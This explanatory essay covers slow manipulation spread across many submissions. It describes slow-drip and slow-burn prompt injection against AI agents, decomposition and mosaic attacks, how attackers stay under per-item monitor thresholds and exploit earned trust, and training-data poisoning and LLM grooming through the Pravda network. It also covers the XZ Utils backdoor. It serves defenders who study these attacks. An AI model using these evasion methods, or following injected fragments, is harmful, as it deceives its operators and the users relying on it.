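# Slow manipulation through many submissions, and risk scores built from a source's history

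## How a slow attack passes a check on each item

Many online systems decide what to accept by checking one item at a time. A spam filter scores an email, a moderation tool scores a post, and the software around an AI assistant scores each user message. A slow attack gets past these checks by spreading its effect over many items, so that no single item is bad enough to block.

Suppose a filter gives every incoming item a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything that scores 0.7 or more. Over a month, someone submits twenty items that each score 0.3. The filter applies its rule correctly to each one, and all twenty pass. If they are comments under news stories, a regular reader may come away believing something false. If they are web pages, they may end up in a language model's training data. If they are entries in an AI assistant's memory, the assistant may later act on them as fact.

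A *submission* is one item given to a system, such as a message, an article, a rating, a code change or a memory entry. Its *source* is the person or thing the system attributes it to, such as an account, a web domain or a contributor to a software project. The filter in the example is a *single-item check* because it judges each submission without the source's history. A *threshold* is the score at which a system blocks, warns or sends a case to a person, and the filter's threshold is 0.7. A *cumulative score* is a number computed from several submissions together.

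Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would also flag plenty of harmless submissions, because many of them score 0.3 too. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, studied attacks on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, and found that a check with a tolerable number of false alarms cannot have a threshold low enough to catch every quiet step. A score of 0.3 therefore means little without the *baseline*, the score that ordinary, harmless submissions typically receive. Corll uses the median score of harmless events, while *SafeDream* (2026), which describes a detector for attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, uses an average over harmless conversations. Twenty submissions at 0.3 from one source look unusual if the baseline is 0.1, but ordinary if it is 0.3.

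A detector's *recall* is the share of real attacks that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises both, so Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, report recall with the false-alarm rate held below 10%. They argue that an operator can stop or review only a small part of its harmless traffic. They also object to counting every flag as a success, because an alarm that arrives after an agent has emailed stolen passwords raises recall but comes too late to protect anyone.

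An operator can't work out from these two rates alone how many alarms will be correct. That also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are attacks. Misuse is rare in the world but common in benchmarks. The main set of split-up tasks that Pramod and colleagues use, for example, holds 582 harmful cases and 583 harmless ones. If a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, nine in ten of its alarms are correct on a test set that is half attacks. On 100,000 cases of which 100 are attacks, the same detector flags 90 attacks and 9,990 harmless cases, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

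### Names for slow attacks

Researchers have not agreed on a name for this kind of slow manipulation. "Epistemic grooming" is a possible name, but the phrase has no settled literature. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) uses "grooming" in its older sense, the process by which an offender prepares a victim for sexual abuse. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) uses "epistemic", which concerns knowledge and belief, for dangers to people's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. Together, the words suggest gradually influencing what a person or a system takes to be true, but the research on this appears under narrower names.

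*LLM grooming* (LLM stands for large language model) is the one closest to propaganda. Danet (2025), in *LLM Grooming*, defines it as the large-scale contamination of training data with biased or deceptive content. Danet distinguishes it from classical data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a dataset that developers have curated, because a groomer floods the public web from which such datasets come. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of a large public web archive, instead treats the phrase as another name for AI poisoning and credits it to the American Sunlight Project, an organisation that studies disinformation. It is also disputed whether the best-known suspected case is grooming. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found little evidence of grooming in a small-scale analysis and proposed gaps in credible information as the more likely explanation.

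*Slow-drip* and *slow-burn* injection are computer security terms for two kinds of prompt injection, which means planting text where an AI system will read it so that the system follows the attacker's instruction instead of its user's. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes a slow-drip attack, in which the attacker spreads the instruction over fifty or more separate sessions, with one harmless-looking fragment in each. Corll's slow-burn attack uses several weak directives within one run of an agent, each below the threshold.

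In *decomposition*, a user splits a task that an AI service would refuse into requests that it will grant, then puts the answers together. In a similar attack, which Azarafrooz calls the *mosaic attack*, the user asks hundreds of harmless questions and uses the answers to reconstruct, for example, a company's internal network addresses.

In all of these attacks, every submission passes and the harm lies in the total. They differ most in where the total builds up. In LLM grooming, it builds up in training data or search results. In slow-drip injection, it may build up in an agent's stored memory, a shared file, or the attention of a human reviewer who sees one support ticket after another. A defender can at least examine these places for what the attacker has added. In decomposition and mosaic attacks, the attacker instead takes material out of the system and collects it in their own notes,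 where the defender can't inspect it. Decomposition also doesn't have to make anyone believe something false. It is included here because it poses the same problem for a check on each item, and because most of the recent measurements come from it.

Harm can also build up without an attacker. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each sympathetic reply is acceptable on its own, but over many sessions the person may find it harder to consider other explanations. The paper presents this as a scenario to investigate and does not claim that it is typical. It also notes that repetition helps people learn, so a long history of similar exchanges is not in itself evidence of harm.

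Researchers have studied slower attacks less than fast ones. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers by the timescale of the threat and found no benchmark for attacks that accumulate across sessions. Azarafrooz released one the same year, covering 26 types of attack, but one author's test set is limited evidence for general claims.

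### Three reasons why an item passes

A submission in a slow attack can pass a check because its signal is weak, because it has no signal and is harmful only in combination with others, or because it is honest and meant to earn trust. These cases need different defences, since a method that works well on one can be useless on another.

One reason a slow attack can pass a check on each item is that each item gives only a *weak signal*. If a cashier's till is two pounds short at the end of a shift, somebody probably miscounted the change, and every till in the shop is out by a little on most days. But if the same till is short after forty shifts and never over, miscounting is no longer a good explanation. Each shift gave too little evidence to act on, but the evidence all pointed the same way. *SafeDream* proposes adding up risk across a conversation for the same reason. The score of any single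 turn is weak and noisy, but the risk rises steadily in a genuine attack, while in a harmless conversation it goes up and down.

Suppose a stranger asks one neighbour when the family at number 12 goes on holiday, asks another who feeds their cat, and asks the postman whether the house has a side gate. People ask such things all the time, but the three answers together make up most of a plan for a burglary. A decomposition attack consists of *harmless parts* like these. Pramod and colleagues formally define it as a set of requests that together suffice for the harmful goal, though no single request does. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, point out that ordinary users ask for the same pieces for ordinary reasons, so a system that blocks a piece blocks those users too, and no improvement in judging the current request alone can remove the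 ambiguity.

Adding up scores does not help here, because the individual scores give no sign of the attack. A monitor has to work out what the pieces would make if someone put them together, which is harder than keeping a total. Corll's small experiment includes one case where accumulation helped and one where it did not. When the agent's task involved copying and uploading code repositories, the detector scored some of the planted directives slightly above the baseline, and the accumulated score rose more than it did for harmless insertions. When the task involved a wider range of file and download actions, the detector gave both attack and harmless actions about 0.42, and accumulation gained nothing. The positive result rests on four attack runs over three tasks, so its size means little. The negative result is more reliable, because a sum of scores cannot separate two groups whose scores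 are the same.

Whether a signal is weak or missing depends partly on the detector. Corll allows that a different detector might have scored the file actions differently, which would have given the cumulative score a signal to add up. Sun and colleagues make the stronger claim that if an attacker and an ordinary user send the same request, no detector that reads only that request can tell them apart. When a cumulative score fails, it matters whether the detector missed a signal or the requests contained none, because a better detector fixes only the first problem.

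A slow attack can also rely on *earned trust*. A man borrows ten pounds from a colleague and pays it back on Friday. He borrows fifty and pays that back too. Some months later he borrows two thousand and disappears. The early repayments were real, and even perfect hindsight would turn up nothing wrong with any of them. Their only effect was to make the colleague willing to lend him a sum that a stranger would have been refused. Unlike the burglar's three answers, they do not combine into anything. Li and colleagues note the same effect in conversation, where a request for information can become more persuasive once trust has developed.

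A source's history helps a monitor catch attacks spread across weak signals, and it can help with attacks split into harmless parts if the monitor reads the parts together. But it can do harm when the attacker behaves well first to earn trust. If good conduct lowers a source's risk score, the attacker's score is lowest at the moment of the attack, and lower than an honest newcomer's. A lender whose borrower repays small loans and then defaults on a large one would have done better to consider the size of the last loan than the borrower's record.

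Real attacks mix these. A contributor with a good name can still split a harmful change into harmless-looking parts.

### What to add up, for how long, and for whom

A system that keeps history has to choose the unit over which it adds up risk. The usual units are a sequence (one conversation, or one run of an agent's actions), a time window (everything in the last day or month) and a source. Many systems use more than one. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) describes scores that security teams compute per user or per machine within a set period.

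Averaging the scores in a sequence is a poor way to combine them, since the average of twenty scores of 0.3 is 0.3, which still passes. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) finds the principle of "accumulation, not averaging" in several neighbouring fields, meaning that more evidence should produce a higher score. But repeated alerts do not always add evidence. One scheme in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* raises the risk with the number of *different* alerts, because an attack in several steps tends to set off several detection rules within a short time. Another lowers the risk of an alert that keeps recurring, which makes sense for a nightly backup that trips the same rule each time. However, this scheme can also lower the risk score of an attacker who repeats one mild act often enough.

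*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) concerns thieves who smuggle a model's parameters out through its answers. It concludes that no rule for pooling scores is correct in general, because every rule depends on the defender's guess about how the attacker will spread out the attempt.

An operator who scores submissions over a time window must decide how long the window should be. The twenty submissions in the opening example arrived over a month, so a one-day window would usually contain only one of them, and the cumulative score would be no better than the single-item check. Chu describes a slower attack, in which a document corrupts an agent's long-term memory during a routine web search and influences its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. Azarafrooz points out that when a log outgrows what a model can read at once, the operator naturally drops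 the oldest messages, which contain the early fragments of a slow attack.

Adding up risk by source requires deciding which submissions share a source. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports a filter for prompt injection that keeps a running record for each source. In a test, after ten submissions below the threshold, the filter blocked a further, lower-scoring submission from the same source. This confirms that the mechanism runs, but is little evidence of how it would perform against attackers who know about it. If the ten submissions had come from ten accounts, each record would have held only one entry. The method depends on *linkage*, the ability to tell that several submissions or accounts belong to one actor. Sun and colleagues distinguish the group of requests that a service can link from the party that actually pools the answers. Linkage can fail in two ways. If the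 service splits one attacker's requests across several histories, the attack can pass. If it merges requests from unrelated people, perhaps because they share an office network, their harmless questions can together look like an attack, leading the service to block them.

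## The Pravda network and the sources AI assistants cite

The best-known suspected case of LLM grooming is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. A year later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published the figures that most accounts still repeat. Verkkouutiset's *Kremlin propaganda kouluttaa lännen chatbotteja tuottamaan narratiiviaan* reports these as 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, with 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, put the 2024 average lower, at about 6,000 a day, with a later peak of 23,000, according to Pulse-Z.

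The Pravda network publishes almost no original writing. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) describes it as an amplifier for Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports on an analysis of hundreds of thousands of articles on the network's German-language site by Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR. She found that 80% of the site's sources were Telegram channels.

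Checking articles one at a time reveals little about the Pravda network. An article might report that the Russian defence ministry claims to have captured a village. The ministry did claim it, and a respectable news agency might run the same sentence. NewsGuard traced 207 provably false claims to the network, and a filter could look for those, but it would pass every slanted story that contains none of them. The signs of manipulation are easier to see in the site as a whole. It does no reporting of its own, has sister sites in dozens of languages, and posts something new every few minutes around the clock, as Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* notes. A system that keeps a record for each domain can judge the site once and apply that judgement to everything it publishes.

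The American Sunlight Project coined the term LLM grooming in a February 2025 report on the network. It meant the mass production and duplication of false narratives online to manipulate what language models say, whether through their training data or by another route. The report inferred this purpose partly from how badly the sites serve human readers. Resilience Media lists the lack of a search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. These flaws support the inference, but a network built cheaply to impress whoever pays for it might look much the same. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes pro-Kremlin propaganda, told a Moscow conference in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide, according to Евроком's *Руската дезинформация прониква в AI чатботовете* (2025). His remark shows that propagandists had this aim, but not that they achieved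 it.

### Two routes into an answer

An article can reach an assistant's answer through training or through search. If developers collect it as training data, the model may reproduce its content much later with no link to the source. If the assistant searches the web while it answers, it may find the article and cite it. An operator can drop a domain from search results at any time, but DFRLab argues that removing harmful content from a trained model requires a full and expensive retraining.

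The evidence on training data comes mainly from DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share, because each monthly crawl covers roughly two billion items. Even if all 40,000 articles were in one crawl, they would make up about one item in 50,000.

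DFRLab expects this material to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but it couldn't test that. It gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known articles to see whether the model would complete them, but Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. The results on older propaganda were mixed. Llama completed a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT, about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But Llama reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by a different Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Developers filter and deduplicate such archives before training, so a page can be in Common Crawl without any model learning from it. Even if a model can complete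 an article from its first sentence, its answers about the subject won't necessarily support the article's view.

Accounts of grooming often cite an experiment that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. The experiment trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on data that included malicious documents, each containing an unusual phrase followed by random text. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the phrase. The larger models trained on more clean data but needed no more malicious documents than the smaller ones. Centrum.cz takes the experiment to show that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model, but the experiment did not test that.

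Making a model produce gibberish on cue is different from changing what it says about the world. The trigger phrase had no ordinary meaning in the training data, so nothing there contradicted the 250 documents. A claim about the war in Ukraine has to compete with everything else in the training data about the war. The experiment's largest model was also about a thirtieth of the size of the Llama model that DFRLab tested. Still, the result makes a small share of the training data less reassuring, because one page in 50,000 is not obviously too few if the number of documents matters more than their share. The closest counterpart in propaganda would be an invented event with an invented name that appears nowhere else in the training data. Whether 250 articles could make a model describe such an event as real remains an open question.

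Live search has a similar weak point. A *data void* is a question on which few credible sources exist, so a search returns whatever is available. Some voids arise because the press ignores a subject, but a propagandist can also create one by inventing a story. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a place in Ukraine that Russian state media falsely reported captured. Mainstream outlets had no capture to cover, so only sites aligned with the Kremlin wrote about it. Lawfare describes false stories that President Zelenskyy had used stolen aid to buy a casino hotel in Cyprus and a yacht called My Legacy, which few honest writers had any reason to mention in connection with him.

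### What the audits asked and what they counted

Published failure rates for AI assistants range from 5% to about 70%, mostly because researchers asked different questions and counted different things as failures.

In a report of March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network and found that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers. The chatbots have changed since then, so the report is now mainly of historical interest. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises it for not publishing its full set of questions or its coding rules, and for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. The paper also says that NewsGuard mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

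That audit, which the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* published in October 2025, did list its questions. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times each from each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three dealt with widely debunked claims, and five copied details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. 8% cited a Pravda site, and most of those warned about the claim or the source. No answers about the widely debunked claims cited Pravda, but 20 of the 160 answers to the questions copied from Pravda stories did. The 8% therefore depends on the mix of questions, and with only 13 of them, replacing a few could have changed it considerably.

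The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that studies the economics of disinformation, deliberately asked about data voids. In 2026 it tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large and analysed 128 answers from each on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%, but these figures include answers that named the source and warned that nobody had confirmed the claim. Among the answers that repeated the claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and presented it as true in 28%, while Mistral flagged or contradicted it in 20% and presented it as true in 48%. Claude therefore presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers on contested claims, and Mistral in about 34%. These rates are much higher than the Harvard audit's comparable figure of 5%, as one would expect from a test made up entirely of data voids. The answers were also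 unstable. When the researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye, its replies ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

The largest of these audits counted sources rather than claims. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom), examined 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews about the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. It found citations of sources that a hostile state owns or influences in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The answers were generally factual, so these are not rates of false answers.

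| Audit | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | The answer repeats the claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, October 2025 | 13 questions, some on well-known claims and some on obscure ones | The answer supports the claim | 5% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | The answer repeats the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
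| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | The Latvian election | The answer cites a hostile-state source | 34.6% Russian, 9.8% English, 4.0% Latvian |

Even within one audit, the failure rate can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a test by the British think tank Demos, whose researchers put 50 narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation under EU sanctions, to five models. In 16.6% of answers, the model treated the material in a way that could serve propaganda. In another 30.9%, it discussed the topic without telling the reader about the sanctioned source. The failure rate could fairly be reported as 16.6% or, if both groups count, 47.5%. OpenAI objected that its model in the test was an older one, since retired, that only developers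 could use.

The wording of a question also affects which sources assistants cite. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* gives an example from the StratCom report, in which 80% of answers to a question about discrimination against Russian speakers in Latvia cited a hostile-state source, compared with 56.7% for a neutral question about minority-language rights. For questions in Russian about Latvia, the share also varied widely between assistants, from 16.8% for OpenAI Search to 57.5% for Gemini.

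### Half a million exposures a month

None of these audits measured what ordinary people see. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tries to estimate this in four steps, and arrives at a minimum of 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month in the EU.

1. *Visits for news.* The researchers multiply each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, taken from a Reuters survey. This treats each user as making one visit a month, which is surely too low. A smaller error runs the other way, because the survey samples adults who are online while the population includes children.
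2. *Visits about Ukraine.* They estimate Ukraine's share of news interest from Google Trends. That tool only shows how popular search terms are relative to one another, so the share depends on which other topics they compared with Ukraine. If they left out popular ones, it is too high. They worry about the opposite error, since someone who searches for "Trump" or "war" may also want news about Ukraine.
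3. *Answers per visit.* They multiply by the average number of prompts in a chatbot visit on any subject. They think people ask more than that about the news, which is plausible.
4. *Answers with Russian influence.* They take 18% of the total, a rate from an ISD audit of four chatbots.

The last step is the weakest, because nobody knows what mix of questions real users ask. The 18% comes from *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), which used equal numbers of neutral questions, biased questions and questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to the neutral questions, 18% of answers to the biased ones and 24% of answers to those demanding evidence. Using the neutral rate lowers the monthly total to about 308,000.

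The 18% also covers openly state-run outlets such as RT and Sputnik, and grooming isn't needed to explain why assistants cite them. Only two links in the whole ISD test led to Pravda sites. If they appeared in two separate answers out of 300, the same arithmetic gives about 19,000 answers a month that cite the network. Because that estimate is based on only two links, it could easily be several times too high or too low. The American Sunlight Project calls its total a conservative baseline, but some of the errors make the total too high. It is better read as a rough guess at how often people in the EU get an answer about Ukraine that cites a Russian state source. Some of those answers will cite the source only to dispute it.

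### Does the volume change anything?

The network's millions of articles may be changing how models answer, or search engines may turn up its articles only where there is little else to find. StratCom has given both kinds of explanation. bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается* (2026) reports that in September 2026 StratCom's director, Jānis Sārts, said someone had most likely poisoned the models deliberately in the context of the Latvian election. He added that a similar test in another country had not produced the same results.

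The full report in November does not support his claim. Citations of hostile-state sources did not increase before the election, although one would expect an increase if someone had been building up to it. In a comparison with the Swedish election, 20.9% of answers in Russian cited such sources, while at most 0.6% did in Swedish, English, Arabic or Somali. Of 4,531 citations of hostile-state sources, 44 came from the Pravda network. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the differences come mainly from how the assistants retrieve sources and not from coordinated interference.

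Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids don't explain most of those citations either. The language of the question explains them better. An assistant that searches in Russian finds Russian-language pages, most of which come from Russia. Assistants cited the Russian foreign ministry, Sputnik and long-established Russian-language websites far more often than anything the Pravda network published. Data voids are still a good explanation for the much rarer citations of Pravda sites, which in the Harvard audit came almost entirely in response to narrow questions.

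The network's volume may matter more than the Harvard audit suggests, because a network that copies everything will fill many data voids without aiming at them. The audit argues that the network isn't targeting voids, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. If volume does matter in this way, grooming and data voids are compatible explanations, since bulk publishing puts an article in place and assistants cite it when they find few other sources.

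Link counts are also weak evidence of whether the network influences models through their training data, because a model that learned a claim in training could repeat it while citing another source or none. A direct test would train two models that differ only in whether their data included the Pravda articles, then ask both the same questions with search switched off. None of the audits above did anything like this. On present evidence, the network has a small effect on what assistants cite, mostly on obscure questions, and its effect on what models have learned is unknown.

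### Blocking by domain

The obvious remedy is to judge the source. An *exclusion list* is a set of domains that an operator removes from search results or training data. A *domain rating* is a score for each site, and the operator chooses a threshold.

This should work well against the Pravda sites themselves. Many of them share one parent address, with names such as NATO.News-Pravda.com and Trump.News-Pravda.com, so a single entry can cover all of those. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered the network out of its training data, along with other domains under EU sanctions. They also filtered the remaining Russian-language material by topic, because so much of it was written under Russia's domestic laws.

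But an assistant can still agree with a claim when the sites spreading it are excluded from its search results. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites and compared 34 matched pairs of answers. The list reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but a large one should have been visible. A likely reason for the small difference is that other sites carried the same claim.

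NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports a better result. In it, the company's chief operating officer says that adding two NewsGuard data sets to commercial models "completely eliminated" a set of Russian false claims from their answers. NewsGuard sells this kind of data and ran the test itself. A filter will also work best on claims its maker has already catalogued, but the claims that matter most in a data void are often new.

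The owner of a domain can leave its record behind by moving to a new one. 24tv.ua's *Russian propaganda in Europe* describes "clone domains" that host the same content at new addresses to get around sanctions. A new domain has no history, and the list is out of date until someone notices it. The operator could treat every unknown domain as suspect, but that would also shut out a new local newspaper.

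Reposts are harder to deal with, because the site that carries the article may have a good record. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) shows that the Pravda network itself reposts content from sanctioned outlets. In the ISD audit, ChatGPT cited an RT article reposted on an Azerbaijani site when answering questions in Italian, Spanish and German. It listed the article alongside verified sources, which made it look like one of them. Grok cited posts on X by RT journalists and pro-Russian influencers, which a list of websites would miss unless it also covered accounts. The next sites may be better disguised. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm, for Wikipedia-style reference sites and fake think tanks meant to shape search results and AI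 answers.

Instead of checking a page's address, an operator could compare its text with what listed sites have already published. That should catch an article copied to an unlisted domain, unless someone has rewritten it. It would also flag a newspaper that quotes the article to refute it, so a person or a second model would have to review each match.

Blocking also goes too far for some of the sources that assistants cite most. The Russian foreign ministry, for example, is the right source for its own statements. Readers still need to know who is speaking, and the assistants rarely made that clear. In the StratCom study, 773 answers drew on selected Russian state media, and only 42 named the outlet in the text. Maristany de las Casas accepts either a blacklist or a clear label that explains the source's ownership and background. A mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken block, because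 the reader can still see the source and judge it.

Since 2022, EU law has determined that RT and Sputnik belong on the list, but a legal list has no effect until an operator applies it. When Reporters Without Borders tested chatbots in June and August 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok reproduced material from sanctioned outlets on request, while Meta AI refused, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Gemini and Mistral's assistant resisted at first but complied after repeated requests.

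Outside sanctions law, organisations decide for themselves which sources to trust. Ukrainian government bodies keep lists of media with clear ties to the Kremlin, and civil society groups there publish white lists of channels they consider accurate. ISD would like AI companies to maintain a shared list of state-attributed sources. NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index judge sites themselves, and each has tested a remedy that relies on those judgements. A site listed by mistake may drop out of an assistant's answers without its readers knowing. Governments can also pressure the people who rate sites. The United States used an immigration policy to ban the Global Disinformation Index's chief executive, Clare Melford, from travelling there, and in July 2026 the organisation welcomed a federal court's decision to stay that policy.

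## XZ Utils: harmful code from a trusted contributor

Rating each domain by its past articles can work against the Pravda sites, but a similar rating would have failed against the contributor who attacked XZ Utils, because nearly all of that contributor's past submissions were useful. XZ Utils is free compression software that many Linux systems include. It is open source, so anyone can read the code and propose a change, called a *patch*. A *maintainer* decides which patches to accept. Lasse Collin, the maintainer, ran the project as an unpaid hobby.

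The attacker used the name Jia Tan. Most of the dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

- 29 October 2021: Jia Tan sends a first patch, which adds a harmless settings file. More patches follow that look fine even in hindsight.
- 22 April 2022: An account named Jigar Kumar complains that a patch by Jia Tan is taking too long, although Collin has already accepted four others. Over the next two months, Kumar and another account, Dennis Ens, press Collin to hand over the project. Collin mentions his long-term mental health problems and reminds them that he isn't paid.
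- 29 June 2022: Collin writes that Jia Tan is "practically a co-maintainer already".
- 30 December 2022: Jia Tan adds changes directly to the code. A co-maintainer could do this without anyone's approval, as The Intercept (2024) explains.
- 23 and 24 February 2024: Jia Tan hides harmful code among the project's test files and publishes version 5.6.0, which contains a *backdoor*, a hidden way into other people's computers. Version 5.6.1 follows on 9 March.
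- 28 March 2024: Andres Freund, a software developer, privately warns Debian, one of the affected Linux systems. He publishes his findings the next day.

Freund found the backdoor while investigating slow remote logins, not while checking contributions, as he explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Logins took 0.8 seconds with the new version of XZ Utils and 0.3 without it. The backdoor let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in, but when Freund found it, it had reached mostly pre-release systems.

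### A risk score that falls until the attack

Collin later reviewed Jia Tan's *commits*, the recorded changes to the code, from December 2022 to March 2024. In his notes on Tukaani, the project's website, he marks nearly all of them as sound, apart from some ordinary bugs and a few choices he disliked. He dates the first commit that prepared for the backdoor to January 2024. He also checked the release packages that Jia Tan built before version 5.6.0 and found nothing malicious in them.

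Suppose a project scores each contributor by the share of their changes that turned out to be harmful. A contributor with 500 sound changes scores zero. If their next change is a backdoor and someone discovers it, the score rises to 1 in 501, or 0.2%. This contributor could submit 26 harmful changes without reaching a 5% threshold, even if the project caught every one. A newcomer who made one honest mistake in ten changes would score 10% if the project couldn't tell a mistake from sabotage.

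A stranger also counts as perfectly safe under this score. A common correction is to start each record with one imaginary harmful change and one imaginary sound one. A stranger then scores 50%, which falls to 8% after ten sound changes, 1% after a hundred and 0.2% after five hundred. This is more sensible for newcomers, but the attacker's risk score is still at its lowest on the day before the attack.

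The real figures are similar. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 690 commits under Jia Tan's name. According to Collin's statement on Tukaani (2024), purging the malicious files from the project's history would have required dropping eight commits. Even with full hindsight, that is about 1.2% of the total. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Colomar's count covers every branch of the code and may include some changes more than once.

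A contributor's past error rate predicts future errors reasonably well but predicts sabotage poorly, because an attacker chooses when to stop behaving well. The reputation of someone who rates other people's posts has the same weakness.

A wider search of Jia Tan's history might have helped a little. *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024) quotes an Ars Technica account of a 2021 change to another project, libarchive, in which the same username replaced a function with a less secure version. Nobody noticed at the time, and if someone had, the change would have been one weak signal against several hundred good changes.

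### The University of Minnesota affair

In 2021, the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, stopped trusting one source and went back over everything it had submitted.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota had been testing whether they could get deliberately flawed patches into the Linux kernel. They sent five patches from two fake accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, and maintainers accepted none of those that contained real bugs. Corbet (2021) explains in *An update on the UMN affair* that the dispute began with a buggy patch that another developer at the university had produced with an experimental tool. Kernel developers suspected that the experiment was still running. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, banned the university from contributing and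 called for its earlier changes to be removed until they had been reviewed again.

The re-review covered 435 commits. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 349 were correct, 39 needed fixing, and 25 had already been fixed by later changes. The other 22 no longer mattered, predated the research group or, in one case, were removed at the author's request. The reviewers found mistakes but no malicious activity in the accepted commits, according to Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* (2021).

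It took a lot of work to establish this. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) notes that the official report thanks 85 kernel developers for reviewing code. They had about two weeks between Kroah-Hartman's call and the report. He had proposed an initial batch of 190 reversals, and the kernel developer Theodore Ts'o (2021) wrote on the mailing list that people were asking for many of them to be dropped.

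About 15% of the university's commits contained mistakes, counting those that someone had already fixed. A score based on mistakes would have rated these honest contributors as fairly risky. Jia Tan's commits had ordinary bugs too, and Collin gives no total, so the two records can't be compared directly. But the number of mistakes in a record mostly reflects skill and the difficulty of the work, and is weak evidence of intent.

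The re-review also depended on linking email addresses to the people who used them. Ts'o quotes another developer, who objected that the 190 reversals missed the addresses used to send the malicious patches. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) adds an address that even the final report left out, a personal account from which a visiting student had sent four patches.

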